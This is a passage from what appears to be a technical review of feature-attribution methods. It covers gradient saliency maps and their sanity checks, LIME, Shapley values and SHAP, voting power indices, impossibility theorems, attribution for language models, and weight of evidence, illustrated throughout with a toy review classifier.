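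*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) confirmed the effect on VGG19, a standard image network. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from logits tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever class the network assigned, while those computed from softmax probabilities did not change. The problem can also arise without tampering. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two ordinary training runs could produce networks with the same outputs around a given input but very different logit gradients.

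The gradient of the softmax probability nearly vanishes when the network is confident. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids this problem, because the difference is the log odds of one class against the other, which doesn't flatten out as the probability approaches 1. The function $g$ also cancels in the difference. With more than two classes, someone has to choose which class to compare against, and that choice determines the question being answered, such as "Why husky and not shih-tzu?"

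If logit gradients can be anything, it is puzzling that they usually look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation is that a classifier contains an unintended model of what its inputs look like. One can read $e^{f_i(x)}$, up to a constant, as the probability density of input $x$ together with class $i$. If the classes are equally common, the logit gradient is then

$$\nabla f_i(x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y=i)$$

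which is the direction in which $x$ would become more typical of class $i$. They tested this idea on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, by adding a term to the training that brought the implied density closer to the real data. The gradients became more structured and scored better as explanations, and moving the density away from the data had the opposite effect. The closer fit reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%.

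This supports their explanation but doesn't prove that it holds for ordinary networks, which they conjecture. If it does, a logit gradient partly shows what makes an image typical of its class. For example, four legs make a picture more typical of a horse but don't help a network tell a horse from a cow.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) looked for maps that change too little, whereas the maps in the previous cases change too much. Their main test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output down, until no learned weights remain. A map that describes what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced. They ran the test in 17 stages on Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, and also ran it on smaller networks.

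A second test retrains a network on the same images with shuffled labels. The network memorises the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images, but does no better than chance on new ones. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Their maps hardly changed in the weight test, even when every weight was random.

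In the Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input maps, a viewer could still make out the bird from the original photograph after several stages of randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues attributed the resemblance to the multiplication by the input. For example, multiplying an image of a digit on a black background by random numbers leaves the background black, so the digit is speckled but still visible.

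Guided backpropagation needs a different explanation. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) proves that the product of a long chain of matrices like those in such methods converges to a rank-1 matrix, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. The lower layers would then produce the same map, stronger or weaker, whatever signal the upper layers send back. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any network. Outlines often match what a viewer expects a network to use.

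The objections started before the full paper appeared, when Sundararajan and Taly replied to an earlier version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), in *A Note about* (2018). Under each Integrated Gradients map, they printed the sum of its raw scores, which approximates the difference between the logits for the image and for the baseline. Rescaling a heatmap hides this sum. Adebayo and colleagues accepted that their rescaling ignores such properties, but argued that this doesn't affect how people see the maps. Both points seem right, since Sundararajan and Taly's objection is about the scores rather than how people see the maps.

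Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map of a trained network and a map of a random one may both highlight the digit. They built tasks in which irrelevant parts of the image were also conspicuous. In one, each input combined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network and only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed the sanity check. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the check is too weak to separate the methods, since both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient pass it on suitable tasks.

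*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that the test gives noisy maps better scores. One of the test's similarity measures depends on the covariance between two maps, and unrelated noise has a covariance of zero. A method that returned random speckles would therefore get close to the best possible score. The plain gradient's map is speckled, which may partly explain its high score.

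Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers of a network are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can recover it, so the lake should stay blank in the map. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip over layers, the logits were still correlated with their original values after a layer was randomised. When the researchers replaced patches of an image with blurred copies, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP matched the effect on the output better than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients did.

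The argument about lower layers no longer holds once those layers are random too, and guided backpropagation barely changed even then. It does fail the test on ordinary photographs, but Yona and Greenfeld's tasks rule out the stronger claim that it ignores the network altogether. A failure is a reason to check a method on a task with a known answer, while passing is only weak evidence for a method because noise also does well on the test.

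Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, changed the saliency method instead of the sanity check. They compute gradient times input for every class and compare the scores at each pixel. A positive score stays in the chosen class's map only if no other class has a higher score at that pixel, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. With $k$ classes and random gradients, each class is equally likely to have the winning score, so the chosen class's score is removed with probability $1 - 1/k$. On ImageNet, the map goes almost blank when any layer is random, while the trained network's maps look about as good as they did without the comparison. The comparison removes outlines that every class shares, but passing the sanity check doesn't establish that the remaining pixels are the right ones.

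### Training networks with smoother gradients

If curvature makes maps fragile, one can train networks to have less of it. Penalizing large gradients during training works but is slow, because it requires differentiating twice. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, get a similar effect by raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Large steps tend to move the network out of regions where a small change to the weights would sharply increase its errors, and into flatter ones.

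A network that is flat with respect to its weights also tends to be flat with respect to its input, because the first layer multiplies the two together. A small change to that layer's weights can therefore have the same effect as a small change to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a version of this under idealised conditions, including that training has nearly converged.

The experiment used ResNet-50, an image network, trained from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sensitivity was measured as the largest change in the map's direction that a small change to the input can cause, with a deduction if the output also changes. Ignoring the deduction, a sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees between two maps, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

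| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 0.61 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |
| Penalty on gradients | 84% | 0.11 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 |
| Standard, with smoother activations substituted afterwards | 10% | 0.00 |

The penalty made training about four times slower, while the larger learning rate didn't slow it. The network in the last row guesses at random among ten classes, yet its maps never change, so stability alone doesn't show that a map is good. Mehrpanah and colleagues also used log-probabilities instead of logits, so adding the same function to every logit can't affect their results.

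The improvement often did not carry over to maps made from a transformer's attention weights. Softmax makes these weights sum to 1, and larger learning rates tend to concentrate them on a few tokens, which leaves them more room to shift. The gain in accuracy may also have arisen because the standard network trained badly at the lower learning rate, since another group's ordinarily trained network reached 96.3% on Imagenette.

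*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) studied adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to increase its errors as much as possible. The resulting maps concentrated on fewer pixels and changed less when random noise was added to the image. But they changed more relative to the change in the logits. For plain gradient maps, a measure of this instability rose from 11.0 to 13.1 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10.

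Blurring the activations after an early layer during adversarial training reduced the first figure to 11.8 and the second only to 2.54. Neither result matched the stability of ordinary training. Accuracy on Imagenette fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training alone, and to 66.6% when blurring was added.

The researchers also showed maps from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a scale of 1 to 5, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.02 with maps from the ordinary networks and 3.14 with the cleaner maps from the blurred ones, even though the blurred networks make about twice as many errors on both datasets.

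### Whether the map or the network is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues defend the methods they tested. They argue that the gradient is correct at each input, before and after the noise is added, so if the two maps differ, the network responds differently at the two inputs. The training experiments support this view, since raising the learning rate cut the maps' sensitivity to a sixth of its earlier level without any change to the attribution method.

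This defence works for someone who wants to know how making a pixel slightly brighter would change the network's output, but not for someone who asks why the network called a photograph a husky. Two photographs that look identical and get the same label with the same confidence should presumably get much the same explanation, but their gradients may differ considerably even when both are correct.

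Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, want to separate faults of the method from faults of the network by changing which inputs one compares. Existing measures treat two inputs as similar if they are close together or look alike. Kiourti and colleagues also require the network to give them similar logits for the predicted class $y$. An input $\tilde{x}$ counts as similar to $x$ if

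$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert \tilde{x} - x\rVert_2 \le \rho$$

where $F_y$ is that logit, and $\delta$ and $\rho$ are limits that the researcher chooses. The robustness score is the average distance between the attributions for $x$ and for similar inputs, so lower is better. To find such inputs, they train a small image generator for each image, which takes about 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 3 minutes for a chest X-ray.

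Kiourti and colleagues compared about eight attribution methods on pairs of networks, one trained well and the other stopped after an epoch or two. The CIFAR-10 pair had accuracies of 83.9% and 56.9%. An older sensitivity measure ranked Integrated Gradients last on the well-trained network and fourth on the undertrained one. For each of the three datasets, the new score ranked the methods in the same order on both networks. They take this as evidence that the score measures the method rather than the network.

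The constant order may only reflect differences in the size of the numbers each method produces, because the definition uses raw distances between attributions. Dividing a method's attributions by ten would improve its score tenfold on any network. The definition also relies on logits, so adding the same function to all of them would change which inputs count as similar without changing any probability.

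A classifier can also give similar outputs for different reasons. The review classifier gives a score of 1 both to a review that contains only "excellent" and to one that contains only "superb". A good attribution method should credit a different word in each, but the new measure would penalize it for this unless $\rho$ is small enough to exclude the pair. Kiourti and colleagues found a similar tension in their results. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method, but its attributions agreed least with how the logit changed when they removed parts of the image. Integrated Gradients was less robust but agreed better.

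## Scores from removing inputs: LIME and Shapley values

An alternative to computing a gradient is to remove a whole component of the input, run the classifier again and see how the output changes. This requires no access to a network's weights, so it works for any classifier, including one available only as an online service. It can also explain the decision itself, which has no useful gradient.

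### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one component at a time. For an image, software covers one patch with a grey square, records how far the score of the class falls, and moves the square to the next patch. For a text, it deletes each word in turn. Let $N$ be the set of all components, and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the components in $S$ remain. The occlusion score of component $i$ is

$$\gamma_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

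The score has the same unit as the classifier's output and depends on the value that replaces the removed component. Scoring $n$ components takes $n + 1$ runs of the classifier.

Deleting either "excellent" or "superb" leaves the review positive because the other word is still there, so both words score 0, as they do with the plain gradient. Removing the absence of "refund" means adding the word, which makes the review negative, so the absence scores 1.

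*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which occlusion scores every component 0. The output is 1 when $x_2$ or $x_3$ is the only component present and 0 otherwise, so removing any one component from the full set of three doesn't change it. Occlusion can also give too much credit. If an output of 1 requires all three components, each scores 1, and the scores add up to 3. Both problems arise because occlusion removes only one component at a time.

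### LIME

Ribeiro and Singh (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME that removes random combinations of components and summarises the results with a linear model. It works as follows:

1. Give each component a switch $z_i$, which is 1 if the component stays and 0 if it goes.
2. Set the switches at random many times, and make an altered copy of the input for each setting.
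3. Run the classifier on every copy to get its output $f(z)$.
4. Give each copy a weight $\pi(z)$, which is larger for copies closer to the original.
5. Choose the coefficients $w$ that minimise the weighted squared error, usually with a limit on how many components may have a coefficient other than zero:

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z_i\Big)^2$$

LIME returns one signed coefficient per component, in the unit of the output. The coefficient estimates how much the output rises when the component is present, averaged over the weighted copies. LIME samples these copies at random, so a second run gives somewhat different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME.

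The review has only eight settings of its three switches, so no sampling is necessary. LIME's usual procedure for text only deletes words and would never test the absence of "refund". Here, turning off the third switch adds that word. Suppose that each change to the review multiplies a copy's weight by a factor $r$:

| $r$ | "excellent" | "superb" | absence of "refund" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all copies count equally) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
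| 1/2 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 8/9 |
| 1/10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.99 |

As the weights concentrate on copies close to the original, the coefficients approach the occlusion scores of 0, 0 and 1. The credit for "excellent" falls by two thirds between the first row and the last, even though the classifier and review are the same. Neither the classifier nor the review determines the right value of $r$, so whoever runs LIME has to choose it.

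The coefficients in the first row add up to 5/4, but the difference to explain is only 1, because the output is 1 with all three components and 0 with none.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values always add up to the right total. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way of dividing a group's earnings among its members. To apply them to a classifier, one treats the components as the members and $v(S)$ as the earnings of the group $S$. One reveals the components one at a time, in a random order, and credits each with the change in $v$ when it appears. The average over all orders is the Shapley value:

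$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in $S$ come before $i$. In every order the changes add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, so the averages do too, which gives completeness. Two components that always have the same effect get the same value, and a component that never changes $v$ gets zero. The values are also additive, so a component's value for the sum of two functions $v$ is the sum of its values for each function. Shapley proved that no other way of dividing the total has all these properties.

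*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, which uses Shapley values to explain a model's output. Its usual $v(S)$ is the output one would expect if one knew only the components in $S$. For the review, let $v(S)$ be the chance of a positive decision given the known components:

| Known components | Chance of a positive decision |
|---|---|
| none | 3/8 |
| one or both words of praise | 1/2 |
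| absence of "refund" | 3/4 |
| absence of "refund" and at least one word of praise | 1 |

There are six orders. "Excellent" comes first in two of them and raises the chance from 3/8 to 1/2, a gain of 1/8. In one order it comes second, after the absence of "refund", and raises the chance from 3/4 to 1. In the other three "superb" has already appeared, so "excellent" adds nothing. The average gain is

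$$\frac{1/8 + 1/8 + 1/4 + 0 + 0 + 0}{6} = \frac{1}{12}$$

"Superb" also gets 1/12. The absence of "refund" adds 3/8 in the two orders where it comes first and 1/2 in the other four, so its Shapley value is 11/24. The three values add up to 5/8, the rise from 3/8 to 1.

Unlike Integrated Gradients, Shapley values depend only on the classifier's outputs for the eight reviews. Two formulas that give the same outputs for those reviews therefore have the same Shapley values, even if they differ at points between them.

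The value of 1/12 is an average of changes in a probability, not the probability of any event, and such an average can be negative. For example, if a review contains only "excellent", the absence of "superb" has a Shapley value of −1/12.

Exact Shapley values need the output for every subset, which for a 20-word text means more than a million. KernelSHAP estimates them with LIME's regression and a particular set of weights. For a copy that keeps $k$ of the $n$ components, the weight is

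$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

The weight is infinite for $k = 0$ and $k = n$, so the linear model must exactly match the output both when every component is present and when none is. The other six copies of the review all get a weight of 1/3, so the only difference from the first row of the LIME table is the exact fit at the two ends. This changes the coefficients from 1/4, 1/4 and 3/4 to 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, which are the Shapley values for the outputs that LIME used. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) also names the exact match to the model's output as a property that distinguishes SHAP from LIME.

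For larger inputs, KernelSHAP samples subsets, and the guarantees then hold only on average. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) checked three of these guarantees for a model that answers questions about images, using 1,500 subsets per input. KernelSHAP's scores did not fully satisfy any of the three, though part of the gap came from noise in the checks.

### When a Shapley value is a probability

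A different choice of $v$ turns the Shapley value into a probability. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the components in $S$ guarantee the decision whatever values the others take, and 0 if they don't. Revealing more components cannot undo a guarantee, so $v$ jumps from 0 to 1 exactly once in every order. The component that causes the jump gets a credit of 1 and the rest get 0. A component's average credit over all orders is the probability that it completes the guarantee in a random order.

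| Order of appearance | Component that completes the guarantee |
|---|---|
| "excellent", "superb", absence of "refund" | absence of "refund" |
| "superb", "excellent", absence of "refund" | absence of "refund" |
| "excellent", absence of "refund", "superb" | absence of "refund" |
| "superb", absence of "refund", "excellent" | absence of "refund" |
| absence of "refund", "excellent", "superb" | "excellent" |
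| absence of "refund", "superb", "excellent" | "superb" |

The probabilities are 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6. Political scientists call this quantity the Shapley-Shubik index, which measures how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

Only the order is random in this index, so how often words occur in reviews doesn't affect it. If "refund" appeared in one review in a thousand instead of one in two, learning that it was absent would add almost no information. Its Shapley value for the chance of a positive decision would drop from 11/24 to about 0.001, but the index would stay at 4/6.

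The use of a random order is also hard to justify, since nobody learns the columns of a table one by one. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) raises this objection and reports a suggestion to use the Banzhaf index when order is unimportant. The Banzhaf index is the probability that a component completes the guarantee when each of the others is known with probability 1/2, independently. "Excellent" completes it only if the absence of "refund" is known and "superb" is not, so its index is 1/4. The absence of "refund" completes it unless both words of praise are unknown, so its index is 3/4. The three indices add up to 5/4, because more than one component can be critical in the same set. The indices equal the LIME coefficients with equal weights.

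*Feature importance scores and lossless feature pruning using Banzhaf power indices* (Kulynych and Troncoso, 2017) computes the Banzhaf index for a neural network classifier and shows that dropping any feature with an index of zero does not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, treat a set of features as a winning coalition if it guarantees the decision, and adapt several voting indices on that basis. They object that ordinary SHAP scores can mislead by giving nonzero values to features that belong to no minimal set that guarantees the decision. In the review with only "excellent", for example, the absence of "superb" belongs to no such set, so its Shapley-Shubik index is 0, but its SHAP score is −1/12. The negative score is still sensible as a measure of evidence, because learning that "superb" is absent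 lowers the chance of a positive decision from 3/8 to 1/4.

Some indices count only minimal guarantees, also called abductive explanations. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) proposes several, including the Holler-Packel index, which is the share of minimal guarantees that contain a given feature. Létoffé and colleagues give a case in which this index fails. Feature 1 alone guarantees the decision, as do features 2, 3, 4 and 5 together with either 6 or 7. The index ranks feature 2 above feature 1 because feature 2 is in two of the three minimal guarantees and feature 1 is in only one. The Banzhaf index gives 61/64 to feature 1 and 3/64 to feature 2, which seems much more accurate.

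All these indices depend on an all-or-nothing guarantee, which is hard to verify for a large network and may be too strict. If some strange combination of the remaining pixels can change the decision no matter which pixels are fixed, only the complete image guarantees the decision, and every pixel gets the same Shapley-Shubik index.

### Questions about nearby inputs

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if an input changed, such as whether a higher income would help a rejected loan applicant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods can do no better than guessing at such questions. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature's attribution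 depends only on that feature's function.

Two lenders might score applicants on income alone. Both give 0 to an applicant with no income, the baseline, and 1 to an applicant who earns \$50,000. By completeness, income's attribution is 1 for both lenders. But the first lender's score keeps rising with income, while the second's peaks at \$40,000 and is falling at \$50,000. The attribution therefore doesn't show whether a raise would help or hurt the applicant.

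The proof generalises this example. When a model depends on a single feature, completeness fixes that feature's attribution as

$$\phi = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

where $X$ comes from the baseline distribution. One can choose any behaviour near $x$ and then alter the model far away from $x$, which changes the second term until the attribution equals any desired number. So for any two behaviours near $x$, there are two models that show them and have the same attribution. Suppose a user tries to tell the behaviours apart from the attribution alone. The worst-case probability of recognising the first behaviour and the worst-case probability of recognising the second then add up to at most 1, and a coin flip does as well.

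The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around $x$, that the baseline distribution extends beyond that neighbourhood, and that the type of model is flexible enough for its output to bend where required. Neural networks that process incomes or pixels usually meet these conditions. The review classifier doesn't, because each of its inputs is either present or absent.

The theorem also concerns the worst case, and training might never produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of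 the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing on the images. The image test put SHAP at a disadvantage because it measured the effect of single pixels, while the SHAP software removed pixels in groups.

Their remedy is to test the model directly, by changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose the output never changes by more than the input does, and we want to know whether altering a pixel by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. By their formula, testing five random values of the pixel detects such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so ten pixels that vary together require about 20,000 runs for the same reliability.

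### Explanations that change with the model

Attributions can also differ between models that are equally good. If "excellent" and "superb" always appear together in the training reviews, a classifier can rely on either word and make the same decisions, and which one it uses may depend on chance.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking puts feature A above feature B whenever the model attributes more to A. A stable ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, a sense of "complete" unrelated to attributions adding up to a total. The theorem assumes that training can produce one model that attributes more to A and another that attributes more to B. A complete ranking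 has to put one feature first, say A. If the ranking is also stable, it puts A first even for the model that attributes more to B, so it is not faithful to that model.

The proof is correct, and a computer has checked it, but most of the work is in the definition of stability. A bank that has to explain the one model it uses needs a faithful ranking and can do without a stable one. The theorem matters to people who read a ranking as a fact about the world, such as what makes borrowers default. (Caraker and colleagues also describe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. They can, since SHAP has both.)

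Caraker and colleagues found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. In a breast cancer dataset, pairs of retrained models disagreed about which of two correlated features mattered more 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Their formula for how lopsided the attributions become is less reliable. For gradient boosting, which builds a sequence of small decision trees, it predicts that with a correlation of 0.9 the trees will use one feature 5.3 times as often as the other, but the measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

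They recommend averaging the attributions over about 25 retrained models and reporting a tie when two features are interchangeable. This brought the rate of reversals below 1%. A tie seems the right answer for two words that always occur together, but the average may not describe the model in use.

Explanations differ even more between different types of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four kinds of tree-based model and one linear model, a logistic regression, on 24 datasets. Their average accuracies ranged from 79% to 83%. The study then compared the SHAP rankings of pairs of models on inputs for which all five made the same decision, a total of 93,510 comparisons. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases, and the two models differed on at least one of the top three features in 76.8%. The average correlation was 0.68 between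 two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. For defendants whom both models rated as likely to reoffend, a tree-based model ranked prior convictions first and the logistic regression ranked age first.

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model rather than to chance in training. The control was a tree-based model retrained on the same data with different random seeds, and its rankings had a correlation of exactly 1. This suggests that the seeds had no effect, as expected with that model's default settings, so the control doesn't show that chance is unimportant. Between pairs of neural networks, where seeds do matter, the correlation fell below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons.

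Two models can make the same decision about a defendant for different reasons, and SHAP can explain each model correctly. So "age was the main factor" is a statement about one model, and it might be false of another model with similar accuracy.

### Language models

A language model chooses the next token from a vocabulary of up to about 200,000, so it is a classifier with one class per token. The newsletter article *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, from Mindful Modeler, describes how to compute Shapley values for the log-probability of the chosen token. Each answer token needs its own analysis, so an eight-token question and a six-token answer give 48 attributions. Each analysis takes at least a couple of hundred runs of the model.

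Some companies don't reveal their models' log-probabilities, so a user can observe only whether the chosen token changes. In that case, $v(S)$ is 1 if the token stays the same and 0 if it changes. As words are added in random order, the choice can switch back and forth, whereas a guarantee continues to hold once it is reached. A word's Shapley value is then the probability that adding it restores the original token, minus the probability that adding it changes the original token to another.

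The removed text also needs a substitute. *Shapley in Context* (2026) uses baseline Shapley values, which compare the input with a fixed reference, for models that process financial text. It argues that these values are consistent with what a financial expert would expect.

In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) explain whole answers instead of single tokens. They give a language model a patient's symptoms and ask for the most likely disease. They remove symptoms in every combination, ask again each time, and convert the answers into embeddings. The value $v(S)$ is the similarity between the embeddings of the new and original answers.

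Language models usually pick tokens at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This breaks completeness. With two symptoms, A and B, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[v(A) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(AB) - v(B)\big]$$

$$\phi_B = \tfrac12\big[v(B) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(AB) - v(A)\big]$$

In the sum, $v(A)$ and $v(B)$ cancel, leaving $v(AB) - v(\emptyset)$. But if the program queries the model separately for each term, $v(A)$ might be 0.7 the first time and 0.5 the second, which would make the total off by 0.1.

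*llmSHAP* solves this by querying the model once for each subset and storing the result. The terms cancel again, and the number of queries for $n$ symptoms falls from $n \cdot 2^n$ to $2^n$. Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing stored results can make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several queries for each subset reduces the noise, but it doesn't restore completeness if a new average is computed for every term.

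The other guarantees have been proved to hold even when outputs are random, so symptoms with equal effects still get equal values and a symptom with no effect still gets zero. But these proofs apply to the effects measured in a particular run. A symptom that the model ignores will still appear to have small effects, because the answers with and without it are separate random draws. Storing the answers doesn't help, since the prompts with and without the symptom are different and each has its own stored answer. A small Shapley value for a language model may therefore be just noise.

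For longer prompts, *llmSHAP* offers a method that takes less computation. It slides a window along the input and removes only components inside it. Each component's score is its average over the windows that contain it. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the prompt, but the results can depend on the order of the components. With a window of two, and the outputs that LIME used for the review, the method gives 1/2 to "excellent", 1/4 to "superb" and 1 to the absence of "refund". The two words of praise are interchangeable in the classifier, but "superb" scores half as much because it also shares a window with the absence of "refund".

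In a small experiment with GPT-4.1 mini and four to ten symptoms, the stored version stayed closest to ordinary Shapley values, and leave-one-out scores varied the most. The ordinary values came from fresh random answers, so some of the differences were probably due to noise in those values.

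## Weighing an input as evidence

A Shapley value averages the changes that a component makes over many contexts. Weight of evidence measures one change in one context, and it uses odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 3/4 corresponds to odds of 3. Let $h$ be a hypothesis, such as "the classifier calls this review positive", and let $e$ be evidence, such as the presence of a word. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which $e$ multiplies the odds of $h$:

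$$\mathrm{woe}(h:e) = \log\frac{O(h\mid e)}{O(h)}, \qquad O(h) = \frac{P(h)}{P(\bar h)}$$

Here $\bar h$ means that $h$ is false.

Before we know which words a review contains, the odds of a positive decision are 3 to 5. Half of the reviews with "excellent" are positive, so the word raises the odds from 3/5 to 1, a factor of 5/3. Three quarters of the reviews without "refund" are positive, so the absence of "refund" raises the odds from 3/5 to 3, a factor of 5. The weight of each piece of evidence is the base-2 logarithm of its factor, which gives 0.74 and 2.32 bits. Evidence that lowers the odds has a negative weight.

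Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, trace the idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce in 1878. They also give a second definition, the log likelihood ratio:

$$\mathrm{woe}(h:e) = \log\frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \bar h)}$$

This compares how common the evidence is when the hypothesis is true with how common it is when the hypothesis is false. The two definitions are equal by Bayes' rule, which gives

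$$P(h\mid e) = \frac{P(e\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}, \qquad P(\bar h\mid e) = \frac{P(e\mid \bar h)\,P(\bar h)}{P(e)}$$

Dividing the first equation by the second cancels $P(e)$:

$$O(h\mid e) = \frac{P(e\mid h)}{P(e\mid \bar h)}\; O(h)$$

Dividing by $O(h)$ and taking logarithms turns one definition into the other. The table of eight reviews confirms it. "Excellent" occurs in two of the three positive reviews and two of the five negative ones, so the ratio of its frequencies is $(2/3)/(2/5) = 5/3$. "Refund" is absent from all three positive reviews and one of the five negative ones, so the ratio for its absence is $1/(1/5) = 5$.

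The second form separates the evidence from the base rate. If people with flu are twice as likely to have a fever as people without it, a fever doubles the odds of flu. Odds of 1 to 100 become 2 to 100, and even odds become 2 to 1. The probability of flu given a fever combines the evidence with the base rate, and people are known to neglect the base rate when interpreting such probabilities.

### Adding up the evidence

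Weights of evidence add up to the total weight of the whole input, provided that each one takes account of the components before it:

$$\mathrm{woe}(h:e_1,\dots,e_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(e_i\mid e_1,\dots,e_{i-1},h)}{P(e_i\mid e_1,\dots,e_{i-1},\bar h)}$$

The order therefore matters. If a reader of the review learns of "excellent" first, it multiplies the odds by 5/3. "Superb" then multiplies them by 1, and the absence of "refund" has infinite weight because it makes the decision certain. If the reader learns of the absence of "refund" first, it multiplies the odds by 5, and the next word of praise has infinite weight. With a fixed rule, the component that completes the guarantee always has infinite weight.

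Weighing each component alone and adding the results, an approximation called naive Bayes, avoids the need to choose an order. For the review, this multiplies the odds by $5/3 \times 5/3 \times 5 = 125/9$, which gives a probability of 0.89 instead of 1. The two differ because the words, though independent across all reviews, are dependent among the positive ones, where a review without "excellent" must contain "superb".

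Real classifiers take inputs with many more components and choose among many more classes. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues put related components into groups, such as patches of an image or sets of similar symptoms, and weigh each group. They also rule out classes in steps. An explanation of a flu diagnosis might first weigh viral diseases against bacterial ones, and then flu against other viral diseases. If each step removes about half of the remaining classes, a classifier with 1,000 classes needs about ten steps.

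An earlier paper by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues applied the method to a classifier of breast tumours. The classifier labelled one tumour malignant because the weights for concavity and compactness outweighed the base rate, radius and area, which all counted slightly against malignancy. A heatmap showing only positive scores would have left out the evidence against malignancy.

The likelihoods are hard to find because most classifiers compute the probability of a class given an input, while the second form needs the probability of an input given a class. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate the likelihoods with a separate model, fitted once using the classifier's own decisions as labels. Any error in that model becomes an error in the weights. Their accuracy test used a naive Bayes classifier and a naive Bayes estimator, so it shows how many samples the method needs when the estimator has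 the right form. As they point out, it doesn't measure what happens when the form is wrong, which seems the more likely problem with photographs or text.

Ten machine-learning practitioners were observed using the method in a small study. Seven struggled with the base rates of the classes, and most of the ten ignored the base rates or used them incorrectly. Some confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. Most participants could still answer questions with the tool, but the study suggests that a well-defined quantity can still be hard to interpret.

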